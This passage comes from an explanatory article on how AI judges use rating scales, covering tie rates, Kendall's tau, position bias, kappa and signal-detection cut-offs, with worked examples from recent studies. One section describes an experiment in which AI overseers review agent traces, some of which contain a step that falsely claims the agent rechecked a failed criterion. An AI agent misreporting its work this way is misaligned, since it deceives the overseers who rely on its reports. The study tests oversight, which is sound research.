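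Other evidence on people is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which a personality questionnaire did worse with a sliding scale than with six options. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues in which people reported their moods six times a day for two weeks, on either a seven-point scale or a slider. The slider ratings correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems.

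### AI judges use 7 to 12 levels of a 0 to 100 scale

Gondara and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI judges, then examined how the scores affected training. They took 4,000 prompts and 15,406 answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions with answers from several models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B each scored every answer in five formats.

In three formats, the judge saw one answer at a time and replied with ACCEPT or REJECT, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. Their prompts differed only in the last instruction. In the "anchored" format, the judge compared each answer with one fixed, slightly above-average answer to the same prompt. In the "tournament" format, it compared every pair of answers to a prompt once, and an answer's score was its average chance of winning. The judges always gave the most probable reply and couldn't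 reason first.

The judges left most of the 0 to 100 scale unused. Each used only 33 to 37 different scores, and between 75 and 99.6 per cent of all the scores a judge gave were multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70 per cent of DeepSeek's output.

Counting the different scores exaggerates how finely a judge distinguishes answers, because a score that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore start from the tie rate, the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a judge gives a share *pᵢ* of answers the score *i*, then

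tie rate = Σ *pᵢ*², and effective levels = 1 / tie rate

A judge that uses five levels equally often has a tie rate of 0.2, which gives it five effective levels. A judge that gives 70 per cent of answers an 85, 20 per cent a 75 and 10 per cent a 45 has a tie rate of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. That gives it 1.85 effective levels, fewer than the two of a yes-or-no judge that accepts half of the answers.

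By this measure, DeepSeek effectively used 7.0 levels of the 0 to 100 scale, Nemotron 8.2 and Qwen 9.9. A second measure, based on entropy, gives less weight to the most common scores and produces a range of 9.1 to 12.4 levels. On the 1 to 5 scale, the models effectively used between 3.3 and 4.4 levels across both measures. Having twenty times as many levels therefore gave two to three times as many effective ones. The 0 to 100 scores had an entropy of about 3.2 to 3.6 bits, out of a possible 6.7.

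Rounding scores to the nearest five may lose little information. In theory, seven well-placed levels keep about 96 per cent of the information in normally distributed evidence, so a judge with seven to twelve effective levels could be reporting nearly all the information it has. We can't tell from the tie rate whether it is, because a judge that picked scores at random would also have many effective levels.

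Across the 15 combinations of format and judge, the format accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in tie rates, and the choice of judge accounted for less than half a per cent. This is partly because two answers must tie at least half the time when only two verdicts are possible. But the three judges also used similar amounts of each scale. Each used at least two-thirds of the capacity of the binary and 1 to 5 formats, but only 7 to 10 per cent of that of the 0 to 100 scale.

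### Ties when someone wants the best answer

Someone building a training set usually wants the best answer to each prompt. With binary verdicts, answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78 per cent of prompts, so a random draw decided which one to keep. Answers tied for the top score on 60 to 66 per cent of prompts with 1 to 5 ratings, and on 40 to 47 per cent with 0 to 100 scores.

A simple probability calculation nearly reproduces the binary figure. Suppose a judge accepts each of four answers to a prompt with a probability of one half, independently of the others. Its verdicts single out one answer only when it accepts exactly one, which happens 4 times in 16. In the other 75 per cent of cases, it accepts several answers or none.

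These are the results for DeepSeek, with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores as the reference:

| Format | Tie rate | Top score tied | τ-b | τ-a | Chose a top-rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | .50 | 78% | .55 | .22 | 51% |
| 1 to 5 | .24 | 60% | .53 | .34 | 58% |
| 0 to 100 | .14 | 45% | .52 | .38 | 61% |
| Anchored | .37 | 23% | .40 | .32 | 53% |
| Tournament | .07 | 5% | .34 | .30 | 54% |

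Choosing at random would have found a top-rated answer 36 per cent of the time, so binary verdicts achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement over chance that 0 to 100 scores did. Qwen's results were similar. Nemotron agreed less with the reference in every format. The reference is an AI model's opinion, and Gondara and colleagues avoid calling agreement with it "accuracy".

### Why τ-b flatters binary verdicts

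The table contains two versions of Kendall's τ, a common measure of how well two rankings agree. On τ-b, binary verdicts come first, and on τ-a they come last. Both versions look at every pair of answers. A pair is concordant if the judge and the reference put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. τ-a is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs, *n*₀. τ-b has the same numerator but a smaller denominator when there are ties:

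τ-b = (concordant − discordant) / √((*n*₀ − *n*₁)(*n*₀ − *n*₂))

Here *n*₁ is the number of pairs on which the judge ties, and *n*₂ the number on which the reference does.

In Gondara and colleagues' example, the reference ranks three answers *a* > *b* > *c*, and a binary judge accepts *a* and *b* and rejects *c*. The judge orders two of the three pairs as the reference does and ties *a* with *b*. So τ-a is 2/3, or 0.67, while τ-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. Someone who uses these verdicts to choose the best answer will get *a* only half the time.

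With a fourth answer, τ-b can be higher for the judge that is worse at picking the best answer. Suppose the reference order is *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. A binary judge accepts *a* and *b* and rejects *c* and *d*, which gives four concordant pairs and two ties. A graded judge ranks them *a* > *c* > *b* > *d*, which gives five concordant pairs and one discordant pair. τ-a is 0.67 for both judges. τ-b is 0.82 for the binary judge and 0.67 for the graded one, although the graded judge always picks the best answer and the binary judge picks it half the time.

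τ-a suits this use because it counts a tie as zero. If the selector breaks ties with a coin, a tied pair is equally likely to come out right or wrong, and its average contribution is zero. Anyone who chooses a response format by τ-b, or who finds it reported in a comparison of judges, should check how many ties there were.

### Position bias in the comparison formats

The tournament had the lowest tie rate and used 14 to 28 effective levels, depending on the judge. But it agreed less with the reference than 0 to 100 scores did, and many of its fine distinctions came from the order of the answers in the prompt.

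Gondara and colleagues measured this position bias by having each judge compare 500 answers with the anchor in both orders. They coded the verdicts from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). A real preference for an answer changes sign when the answer moves from first to second place, and a preference for a place does not. With *p* for the preference for the answer and *b* for the bias towards first place, the two verdicts are

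*v*₁ = *p* + *b* and *v*₂ = −*p* + *b*, so *b* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2

The average bias was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, which favoured the second answer, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which favoured the first. The judges also compared each of 4,000 answers with itself, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. Qwen gave a tie in 99.6 per cent of these comparisons and DeepSeek in 95.8 per cent, but Nemotron in only 42.3 per cent.

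In the tournament, the answer listed first for a prompt always appeared first in its comparisons, and the answer listed last always appeared second. For prompts with four answers, Nemotron chose the first-listed answer 67.5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6 per cent of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be close to 25 per cent. The tournament's poor results are therefore at least partly due to its design, and running each comparison in both orders might have improved them.

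### Training on the selected answers

To see whether these differences affected models trained on the selected data, Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's scores to choose training answers. For each format, they kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then only the top 10, 25 or 50 per cent of those. They also built comparison sets by choosing answers at random or by length. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, three times on each set and three times on all 15,406 answers, producing 66 models. Each model answered 300 new prompts, and four other judges compared its answers with the best-rated answers in the collection.

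Models trained on selected answers generally did better than models trained on random ones. At the 50 per cent level, selecting answers by 1 to 5 ratings gave win rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than random selection, with all four evaluation judges. Selecting by binary verdicts gave a gain of 3 to 9 points, which was statistically significant for three of the four judges.

No format clearly beat another under more than one evaluation judge, so the experiment did not establish a ranking of formats. However, models trained with binary verdicts scored below those trained with 1 to 5 ratings in all 12 combinations of evaluation judge and share of data kept, and below those trained with 0 to 100 scores in 11 of 12. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because the four judges evaluated the same models. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 3 to 5 points, so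 it may have missed a small disadvantage of binary verdicts.

The formats led to different selections of data. At the 10 per cent level, the sets selected under two formats shared on average only 2 per cent of their combined answers. Since the trained models were still about equally good, the collection probably contained many different sets of good answers. Drawing at random from the accepted answers does little harm when most of them are good enough. It might do more harm in a collection where only a few answers are worth having, but Gondara and colleagues tested only one collection.

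Their results also apply only to judges that give their single most probable reply. Averaging all possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, would produce a nearly continuous score, even from a yes-or-no question.

### A range of 0 to 5 and agreement with people

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the scale on which AI judges agree most closely with people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality.

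Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 only when two sets of scores are identical. If a model scored everything one point higher than people did, an ordinary correlation would still be perfect, but the intraclass correlation would fall. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was .853 on the 0 to 5 scale, .840 on 0 to 100 and .805 on 0 to 10.

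Li and colleagues varied the range of the numbers, not how many levels there were, so this result doesn't show that AI judges do best with five or six levels. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a rater who scored in halves had 11 levels between 0 and 5. The study also didn't test a binary format. If finer scales were the problem, 0 to 100 should also have done worse than 0 to 10, but it did better. The best range also depended on the task, with 0 to 100 best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0 to 10 best for open-ended questions.

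They also compared the scores each model gave the same items on different scales. For toxicity, the intraclass correlation averaged about .95, so changing the range made little difference. For open-ended answers, it averaged .74, and for the smallest model, Mistral-7B, it was .48. Changing the range may have altered how these models judged the answers, not only the numbers they reported. But the models sampled their replies at random, so some of the disagreement would probably have appeared even if they had scored the items twice on the same scale.

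### The graded response model

A judge's raw scores mix up the quality of the outputs with the judge's habits in using the scale. The graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969 for educational and psychological tests, separates the two. Choi and colleagues applied it to seven AI judges. For an output of quality *q*, the probability of a rating of *k* or higher is

P(rating ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*q* − βₖ)))

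Each threshold βₖ is the quality *q* at which the judge is equally likely to give a rating of at least *k* or a lower one. The parameter α describes how sharply the ratings respond to quality. When α is large, a small rise in quality past βₖ makes a rating of at least *k* almost certain, and when α is near zero, the ratings barely depend on quality.

The median function from the first section has a quality of −0.6, and the cut points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If α = 2, the probability of a rating of at least 2 is 0.86 and of at least 3 is 0.45, so the probability of exactly 2 is 0.41. The probability of a 3 is 0.35, and of a 1 is 0.14. If α were 6, the probability of a 2 would rise to 0.64.

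Choi and colleagues had each judge rate the same outputs with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They estimated separate thresholds and a separate α for each version, but a single quality value for each output. They treated .7 as the minimum acceptable reliability for these quality estimates.

One of Choi and colleagues' benchmarks, a set of chatbot replies called TopicalChat, has both yes-or-no and three-point criteria. The seven judges' reliability was between .34 and .53 on the yes-or-no question of whether a reply was understandable, and between .70 and .73 on the other yes-or-no question, whether a reply used the facts supplied. Reliability averaged .80 on the three criteria with three-point scales. The average rose to .93 when the researchers changed those to five-point scales, and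 was also .93 with seven-point scales.

These numbers are close to what the rating formats alone would produce. If a judge gives an output the same rating in all four versions, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about where in its band the output lies. Reliability is then roughly the share of variance that the bands preserve, which for a bell curve is at most 64 per cent with two levels, 81 per cent with three and 92 per cent with five. A perfectly consistent yes-or-no judge can therefore fail the .7 test. The low values for understandability would be expected if the judge gave the same answer to between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the replies, perhaps because most were easy to understand.

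By this reasoning, the seven-point scale should have reached 96 per cent, but it didn't. The judges may have left the extra levels unused or used them less consistently. AI judges stopped benefiting from more levels at about the same point as Preston and Colman's participants.

AI judges can be highly reliable and still disagree with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a related model to 17 AI judges' 1 to 5 ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The reliability of the judges' combined quality estimates was .95, compared with .86 for a panel of eight people, but the correlation between the two panels' estimates was only .37. When the comparison included only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was .69, so some of the disagreement came from weaker raters on both sides.

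### Raw agreement overstates reliability

Many people check an AI judge by counting how often its verdict matches a human's. Norman and colleagues did this for 21 judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments, and compared the result with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

The clearest cases are the two benchmarks in which one answer of each pair is known to be better. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the correct answer 66 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only .28, a weaker result than the percentage may suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 96 per cent of the time and had a kappa of .88. On RewardBench, which has about 3,000 easier pairs, Llama's figures were 89 per cent and .77.

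When the two possible verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one half and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one. Agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of .80, and 66 per cent gives .32. Raw agreement exceeds kappa by the share of wrong verdicts, so it overstates the performance of bad judges more than that of good ones. In Norman and colleagues' results, the average gap between them was 24 percentage points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

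Norman and colleagues report a larger gap between raw agreement and kappa, 39 points, on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, where people could also call a tie. Chance agreement can't explain most of this gap. If the three answers were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and a raw agreement of 85 per cent would give a kappa of about .78, but the judges with that level of agreement had kappas of around .5. Norman and colleagues left out the pairs that people called ties when calculating raw agreement, but apparently included them for kappa. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw none.

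Raw agreement also makes binary formats look better than graded ones. Two raters who choose at random among equally likely options will agree half the time if there are two options and a fifth of the time if there are five.

Repeating the same judgment doesn't solve this. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, at .992. It also had the worst position bias, picking one position 19 percentage points more often than an even split. On JudgeBench, it changed 37 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less consistent on MT-Bench, at .958, but had almost no position bias and changed 2 per cent of its JudgeBench verdicts after a swap.

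## Where the cut-off sits, and how to tell strictness from discrimination

An evaluator that passes a faulty output may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it but not found the evidence strong enough to reject the output. Accuracy alone doesn't separate these two failures. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared how two small language models decided whether a request needed a software tool. Averaged over requests that needed the tool and requests that didn't, Gemma-2-9b was right 65 per cent of the time and Phi-3.5-mini 64 per cent. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it for most requests, including many that didn't need it.

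Signal detection theory separates an evaluator's discrimination from its cut-off. Discrimination is how well the evaluator can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and the cut-off is how much evidence it needs before it rejects an output. Psychologists use the theory for many kinds of yes-or-no decision. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, for example, applies it to people who inspect luggage.

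### One evaluator at three cut-offs

The theory assumes that every output is either faulty or sound. Here *x* now stands for evidence of a fault, so a high value is bad. Because the evidence contains error, its values form two overlapping bell curves, one for faulty outputs and one for sound ones. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and *x* is measured from the point midway between their centres. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres. The evidence averages d′/2 for faulty outputs and −d′/2 for sound ones. The evaluator rejects an output if *x* is above the cut-off *c*.

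Rejecting a faulty output is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* are the areas of the two curves above the cut-off:

*H* = Φ(d′/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−d′/2 − *c*)

Let *z* be the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into standard deviations, so that *z*(.84) is about 1, *z*(.50) is 0 and *z*(.16) is about −1. Then *z*(*H*) = d′/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −d′/2 − *c*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only d′, and adding them leaves only *c*:

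d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The table shows an evaluator with d′ = 2 at three cut-offs. A negative *c* means that it rejects outputs on weak evidence.

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if half of outputs are faulty | Accuracy if one in ten is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, *c* = −1 | .98 | .50 | 74% | 55% |
| Neutral, *c* = 0 | .84 | .16 | 84% | 84% |
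| Lenient, *c* = 1 | .50 | .02 | 74% | 93% |

The evaluator's ability to distinguish faulty from sound outputs is the same in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 55 to 93 per cent. The lenient version is the most accurate, even though it misses half of all faults. Accepting every output would give an accuracy of 90 per cent.

### What verdicts show with and without the right answers

An operator who has only the verdicts knows just the share of outputs rejected. If that share is 26 per cent, the evaluator might be the lenient one in the table, judging outputs of which half are faulty. It could also be a perfect evaluator judging outputs of which 26 per cent are faulty, or one that rejects 26 per cent of outputs at random. The operator therefore cannot determine either d′ or *c*.

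If people have checked some of the outputs, the operator can calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. This pair is one point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The formulas above convert the pair into d′ and *c*, but they assume that the two bell curves are equally wide.

Suppose instead that the evidence for faulty outputs is more spread out, because some faults are glaring and others barely visible. Let the sound outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the faulty ones 1.67, with centres 2 apart. With the cut-off at the centre of the sound outputs, the hit rate is .88 and the false-alarm rate .50, so the formula gives a d′ of 1.2. With the cut-off at the centre of the faulty outputs, the hit rate is .50 and the false-alarm rate .02, so d′ is 2.0. Moving the cut-off has raised d′ even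 though the evaluator is no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for memory experiments, with 10,000 simulated experiments for each of 1,962 combinations of settings. Each experiment compared two conditions with the same discrimination but different cut-offs, so a statistical test should have found a difference in discrimination only 5 per cent of the time. Tests based on d′ found a difference more often than that when the curves had unequal widths. Earlier simulations by Rotello and colleagues had shown that larger samples make this worse, with error rates that can reach 100 per cent, so a bigger evaluation set would not protect a developer who compares two judges by d′.

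### Graded ratings trace the curve

An analyst can treat each cut point of a rating scale as a cut-off. Suppose the evaluator with d′ = 2 rates 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with cut points at 1, 0 and −1:

| Rating | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 34 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 34 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |

Counting only the 1s as rejections gives a hit rate of .50 and a false-alarm rate of .02. Counting the 1s and 2s gives .84 and .16, and counting everything except the 4s gives .98 and .50, so one set of ratings gives all three rows of the earlier table. A yes-or-no verdict with a confidence rating works the same way. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* describes how a verdict and three levels of confidence combine into six classes, which give five points on the curve.

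The analyst can also use these points to test the assumption of equal widths. If both distributions are bell curves, plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) gives a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for sound outputs divided by the one for faulty outputs. The ratings above give the points (−2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 2), so the slope is 1 and the widths are equal. A single pair of rates gives only one point, which isn't enough to determine the slope.

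Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured this slope in three small language models, using 168,000 answers to factual questions. The evidence was the probability a model gave its own answer, and the task was to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and below 0.7 for the two models trained to follow instructions. Studies of human memory find a slope of about 0.8. The result is a reason not to assume equal widths in AI judges, although these models were not judging other systems' outputs.

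With an estimate *s* of the slope, an analyst can replace d′ with a measure that allows for unequal widths:

*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* *z*(*F*)]

In the example with unequal widths, *s* is 0.6 and *d*ₐ is 1.46 at both cut-offs. In Levi and colleagues' simulations, the error rate for *d*ₐ stayed at about 5 per cent when the evidence followed bell curves but rose when it had a different shape.

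Many evaluations instead report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output gives stronger evidence of a fault than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for an evaluator that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For d′ = 2 and equal widths it is 0.92, so an evaluator comparing a faulty output with a sound one should pick the sound one 92% of the time.

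AUROC doesn't require bell curves, but it does require ratings with enough levels. Analysts usually join the known points with straight lines, which miss more of the area under the true curve when there are fewer levels. The four-level ratings above give an AUROC of 0.90. The same evaluator's binary verdicts give 0.84 with the cut-off at 0 and 0.74 with the cut-off at 1 or −1, so an AUROC calculated from verdicts again mixes discrimination with strictness. Even an accurate AUROC leaves out where the cut-off lies, as Cacioli points out, and anyone using the evaluator as a gate needs to know that too.

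### The best cut-off depends on faults and costs

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) sets out how to calculate the best cut-off for a given purpose. Let *M* be the loss from a miss (accepting a faulty output) and *A* the loss from a false alarm (rejecting a sound one). Accepting an output with evidence *x* has an expected loss of P(faulty | *x*) × *M*, and rejecting it has an expected loss of P(sound | *x*) × *A*. Rejection has the lower expected loss when the odds that the output is faulty, given *x*, are greater than *A*/*M*.

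By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before anyone looked, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the height of the faulty curve at *x* divided by the height of the sound one. For bell curves of equal width, this ratio of heights is e^(d′*x*). The evaluator should therefore reject when

e^(d′*x*) × π/(1 − π) > *A*/*M*

Taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

*c** = [ln((1 − π)/π) + ln(*A*/*M*)] / d′

When d′ = 2, half of the outputs are faulty, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 0. If only one output in ten is faulty, it rises to 1.1, because a suspicious-looking output is more likely to be sound than before. If a miss is also nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two effects cancel and the best cut-off returns to 0. A better evaluator needs smaller adjustments because they are divided by d′.

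A binary verdict has one choice of cut-off built into it. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off at 0 when half of a model's outputs are faulty, and the model then improves until only one in ten is faulty. At the old cut-off, 16 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, whereas accepting every output would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Of the outputs the judge rejects, 63 per cent are sound. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the developer would do better to ignore these verdicts, even though the judge still distinguishes sound outputs from faulty ones as well as before. If the developer had stored the judge's scores, they could move the cut-off to 1.1 and reduce the errors to 7 per cent.

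### Bits about a two-valued truth

When half of the outputs are faulty, there is one bit to learn about each. An evaluator with d′ = 2 and a neutral cut-off passes 16 per cent of faulty outputs and rejects 16 per cent of sound ones, so its verdict leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty and provides 0.37 bits of information. The evidence *x* provides about 0.49 bits, which is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains on average once *x* is known.

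The verdict keeps about three-quarters of the information. Moving the cut-off to 1 or −1 reduces the information it carries to 0.25 bits, compared with 0.45 bits for the four-level rating.

### Prompts, models and versions move the cut-off

An AI judge's cut-off can shift without anyone intending it. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. They tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Accuracy averaged 96.5 per cent and hardly varied, but the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections did. Detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that were wrong acceptances by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. A judge with average accuracy makes only 21 errors on 600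 answers, so the 28.9-point drop amounts to about six verdicts. The answer key also came partly from the judges' own majority vote.

The effect is larger when the operator changes the standard on purpose. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric changed 32 to 70.5 per cent of four judges' safety verdicts, and at least 99 per cent of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Operators can therefore move a judge's cut-off by rewording the rubric, but they can't easily predict how far it will move.

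Updating the judge can also move the cut-off. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common expectation that a newer judge will be harsher by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, while the new Gemma was stricter on purpose-built test cases and less clearly so on real proposals. The new Mistral gave a higher average score, but 93 per cent of its scores on real proposals were identical, and 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent changed. Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 checks on reference proposals before relying on a new version.

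Dong and colleagues moved the cut-off directly by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations. As a result, one Mistral model used a tool for 55 per cent of requests, up from 37 per cent, and *c* fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points.

### Longer accounts of the work made AI overseers stricter

A September 2026 experiment shows how much an accuracy figure can leave out. An AI agent often gives its answer with a procedural trace, a written account of the steps it supposedly took. People worry that a judge will trust a thorough-looking trace and miss errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five judges, which they call overseers, and 19 restaurant recommendations based on real Yelp reviews.

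In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The assistant recommended either a restaurant that met all three criteria or one that was too expensive, and the reviews shown included a complaint about an $80 meal. The overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation and state its confidence from 0 to 100. In every task, the faulty recommendation failed exactly one criterion, and the overseer could see a review that exposed the fault.

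The recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed trace that went through each criterion, or a detailed trace with an extra step. For faulty recommendations, this extra step falsely stated that the assistant had re-examined the very criterion that the restaurant failed. In half of the trials each review carried the name of its restaurant, and in the other half it did not. With three runs of every combination, the experiment produced 4,551 usable judgments. These are the combined results for reviews without names:

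| Trace | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .99 | .39 | .80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | .99 | .50 | .75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 1.00 | .60 | .70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra check | 1.00 | .60 | .70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every faulty recommendation, and in 98 per cent of those cases they named the criterion that the restaurant failed. But as the traces became more elaborate, they also rejected a growing number of sound recommendations. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, and someone who saw only that drop might replace the overseers with more capable ones when the problem was their strictness.

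The size of the shift depended on the model. Between no trace and the most elaborate one, Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent, MiniMax-M2.5's from 53 to 75 and Gemma-3-27B's from 37 to 58. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22 to 30 and from 26 to 37 per cent. The extra step made the trace longer without raising false alarms further, so length alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

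In about 60 per cent of the false alarms with unnamed reviews, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared when the reviews included restaurant names. With the most elaborate trace, names reduced the false-alarm rate from 96 to 65 per cent for Qwen and from 58 to 30 per cent for Gemma. Names give the overseer facts it lacked, so some of this improvement may come from better discrimination rather than a more lenient cut-off. Even with names, false alarms rose with the trace for the three open models. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it.

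The near-perfect hit rates make the d′ column less informative than it looks. A hit rate of exactly 1 would give an infinite d′, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues used a standard correction that adds half a hit and one trial. For the last two rows, this turns about 285 hits out of 285 into 285.5 out of 286, so the resulting d′ of about 2.7 partly reflects the number of trials. With ten times as many trials and still no misses, the same correction would give about 3.3. A true miss rate of 1 per cent would also fit the data, and d′ would then be near 2.1. The experiment shows that false alarms rose sharply without any loss of hits, but it can't show that discrimination stayed the same, or what a persuasive trace does when the fault is hard to find.

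The overseers' confidence did not always help identify false alarms. Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, and Claude Opus 4.6's were 66.1 and 79.8. To decide which rejections to recheck, an operator would need to know how confidence differs between wrong and right rejections, which these figures don't show.

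Whether the stricter cut-off is worse depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Adding a detailed trace lowers the miss rate from 1.4 per cent to zero but raises the false-alarm rate from 39 to 60 per cent. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are faulty, this is worthwhile only when a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

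### A reviewer that looked useless until the cut-off moved

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that resetting the cut-off reversed the ranking of two methods. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, assess papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. In direct rating, the model gave each paper a score from 1 to 10. In the other method, the model compared papers in pairs. Huang and Zhou used the Elo system from chess to turn each paper's wins and losses into a rating, then rescaled the ratings to fill the range from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 6 or more as acceptance, both for the model's scores and for the human reviewers' average.

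On a sample of 232 papers, direct rating rejected only 4.3 per cent of the papers that people had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66.4 per cent. Kappa, which measures agreement with people beyond chance, was .034 for direct rating and .267 for Elo. The two methods separated good papers from bad ones about equally well, with an AUROC of .682 for direct rating and .672 for Elo. Direct rating had the lower rejection rate and kappa because its scores were too high, with 97 per cent of them between 6 and 8.

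Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, using the average of three direct ratings for each paper. They also reset each method's cut-off so that it rejected about as many papers as people did. These are the results for the 8,655 papers that had not been withdrawn:

| Method | Cut-off | Share of below-6 papers rejected | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 6 | 0.5% | 40.8% | .004 |
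| Direct rating | Reset | 66.9% | 57.7% | .112 |
| Elo | 6 | 61.4% | 55.3% | .076 |
| Elo | Reset | 62.7% | 55.6% | .079 |
| Rejecting every paper | None | 100% | 59.5% | 0 |

Resetting the cut-off for direct rating to 7.67 put direct rating ahead of Elo, with about a quarter as many calls to the model. Elo had little to gain from a reset, because stretching its ratings over the whole scale had already placed many of them below 6. Collecting more ratings does not have the same effect. When Huang and Zhou averaged five direct ratings of each paper in the smaller sample, the papers' order matched the human order more closely, but kappa at a cut-off of 6 stayed at about .05.

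Huang and Zhou could make this correction because they had stored the scores. They also needed the share of papers that people reject, which an operator would have to estimate from a checked sample.

Even with the cut-off reset, this model isn't usable for screening papers. The reset results correspond to a d′ of only about 0.3 for direct rating and 0.2 for Elo. With so little discrimination, the formula for the most accurate cut-off would have direct rating reject about 91 per cent of papers. It would then be right about 60 per cent of the time, half a percentage point more often than if it rejected every paper.

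## The confidence behind a verdict and its value for review

A judge that answers only yes or no provides no scores for adjusting its cut-off, but a language model computes something similar to a score each time it writes a verdict.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits, written ℓ, into probabilities that add up to 1:

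*q*(*v*) = e^(ℓᵥ) / Σᵤ e^(ℓᵤ)

Where the verdict belongs, most of the probability usually falls on a few tokens such as "Yes", "yes", "No" and "no". The verdict probability adds up the spellings of each answer and leaves out everything else. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, write it as

*p*(yes) = *q*(yes) / [*q*(yes) + *q*(no)]

where *q*(yes) and *q*(no) are the total probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and no.

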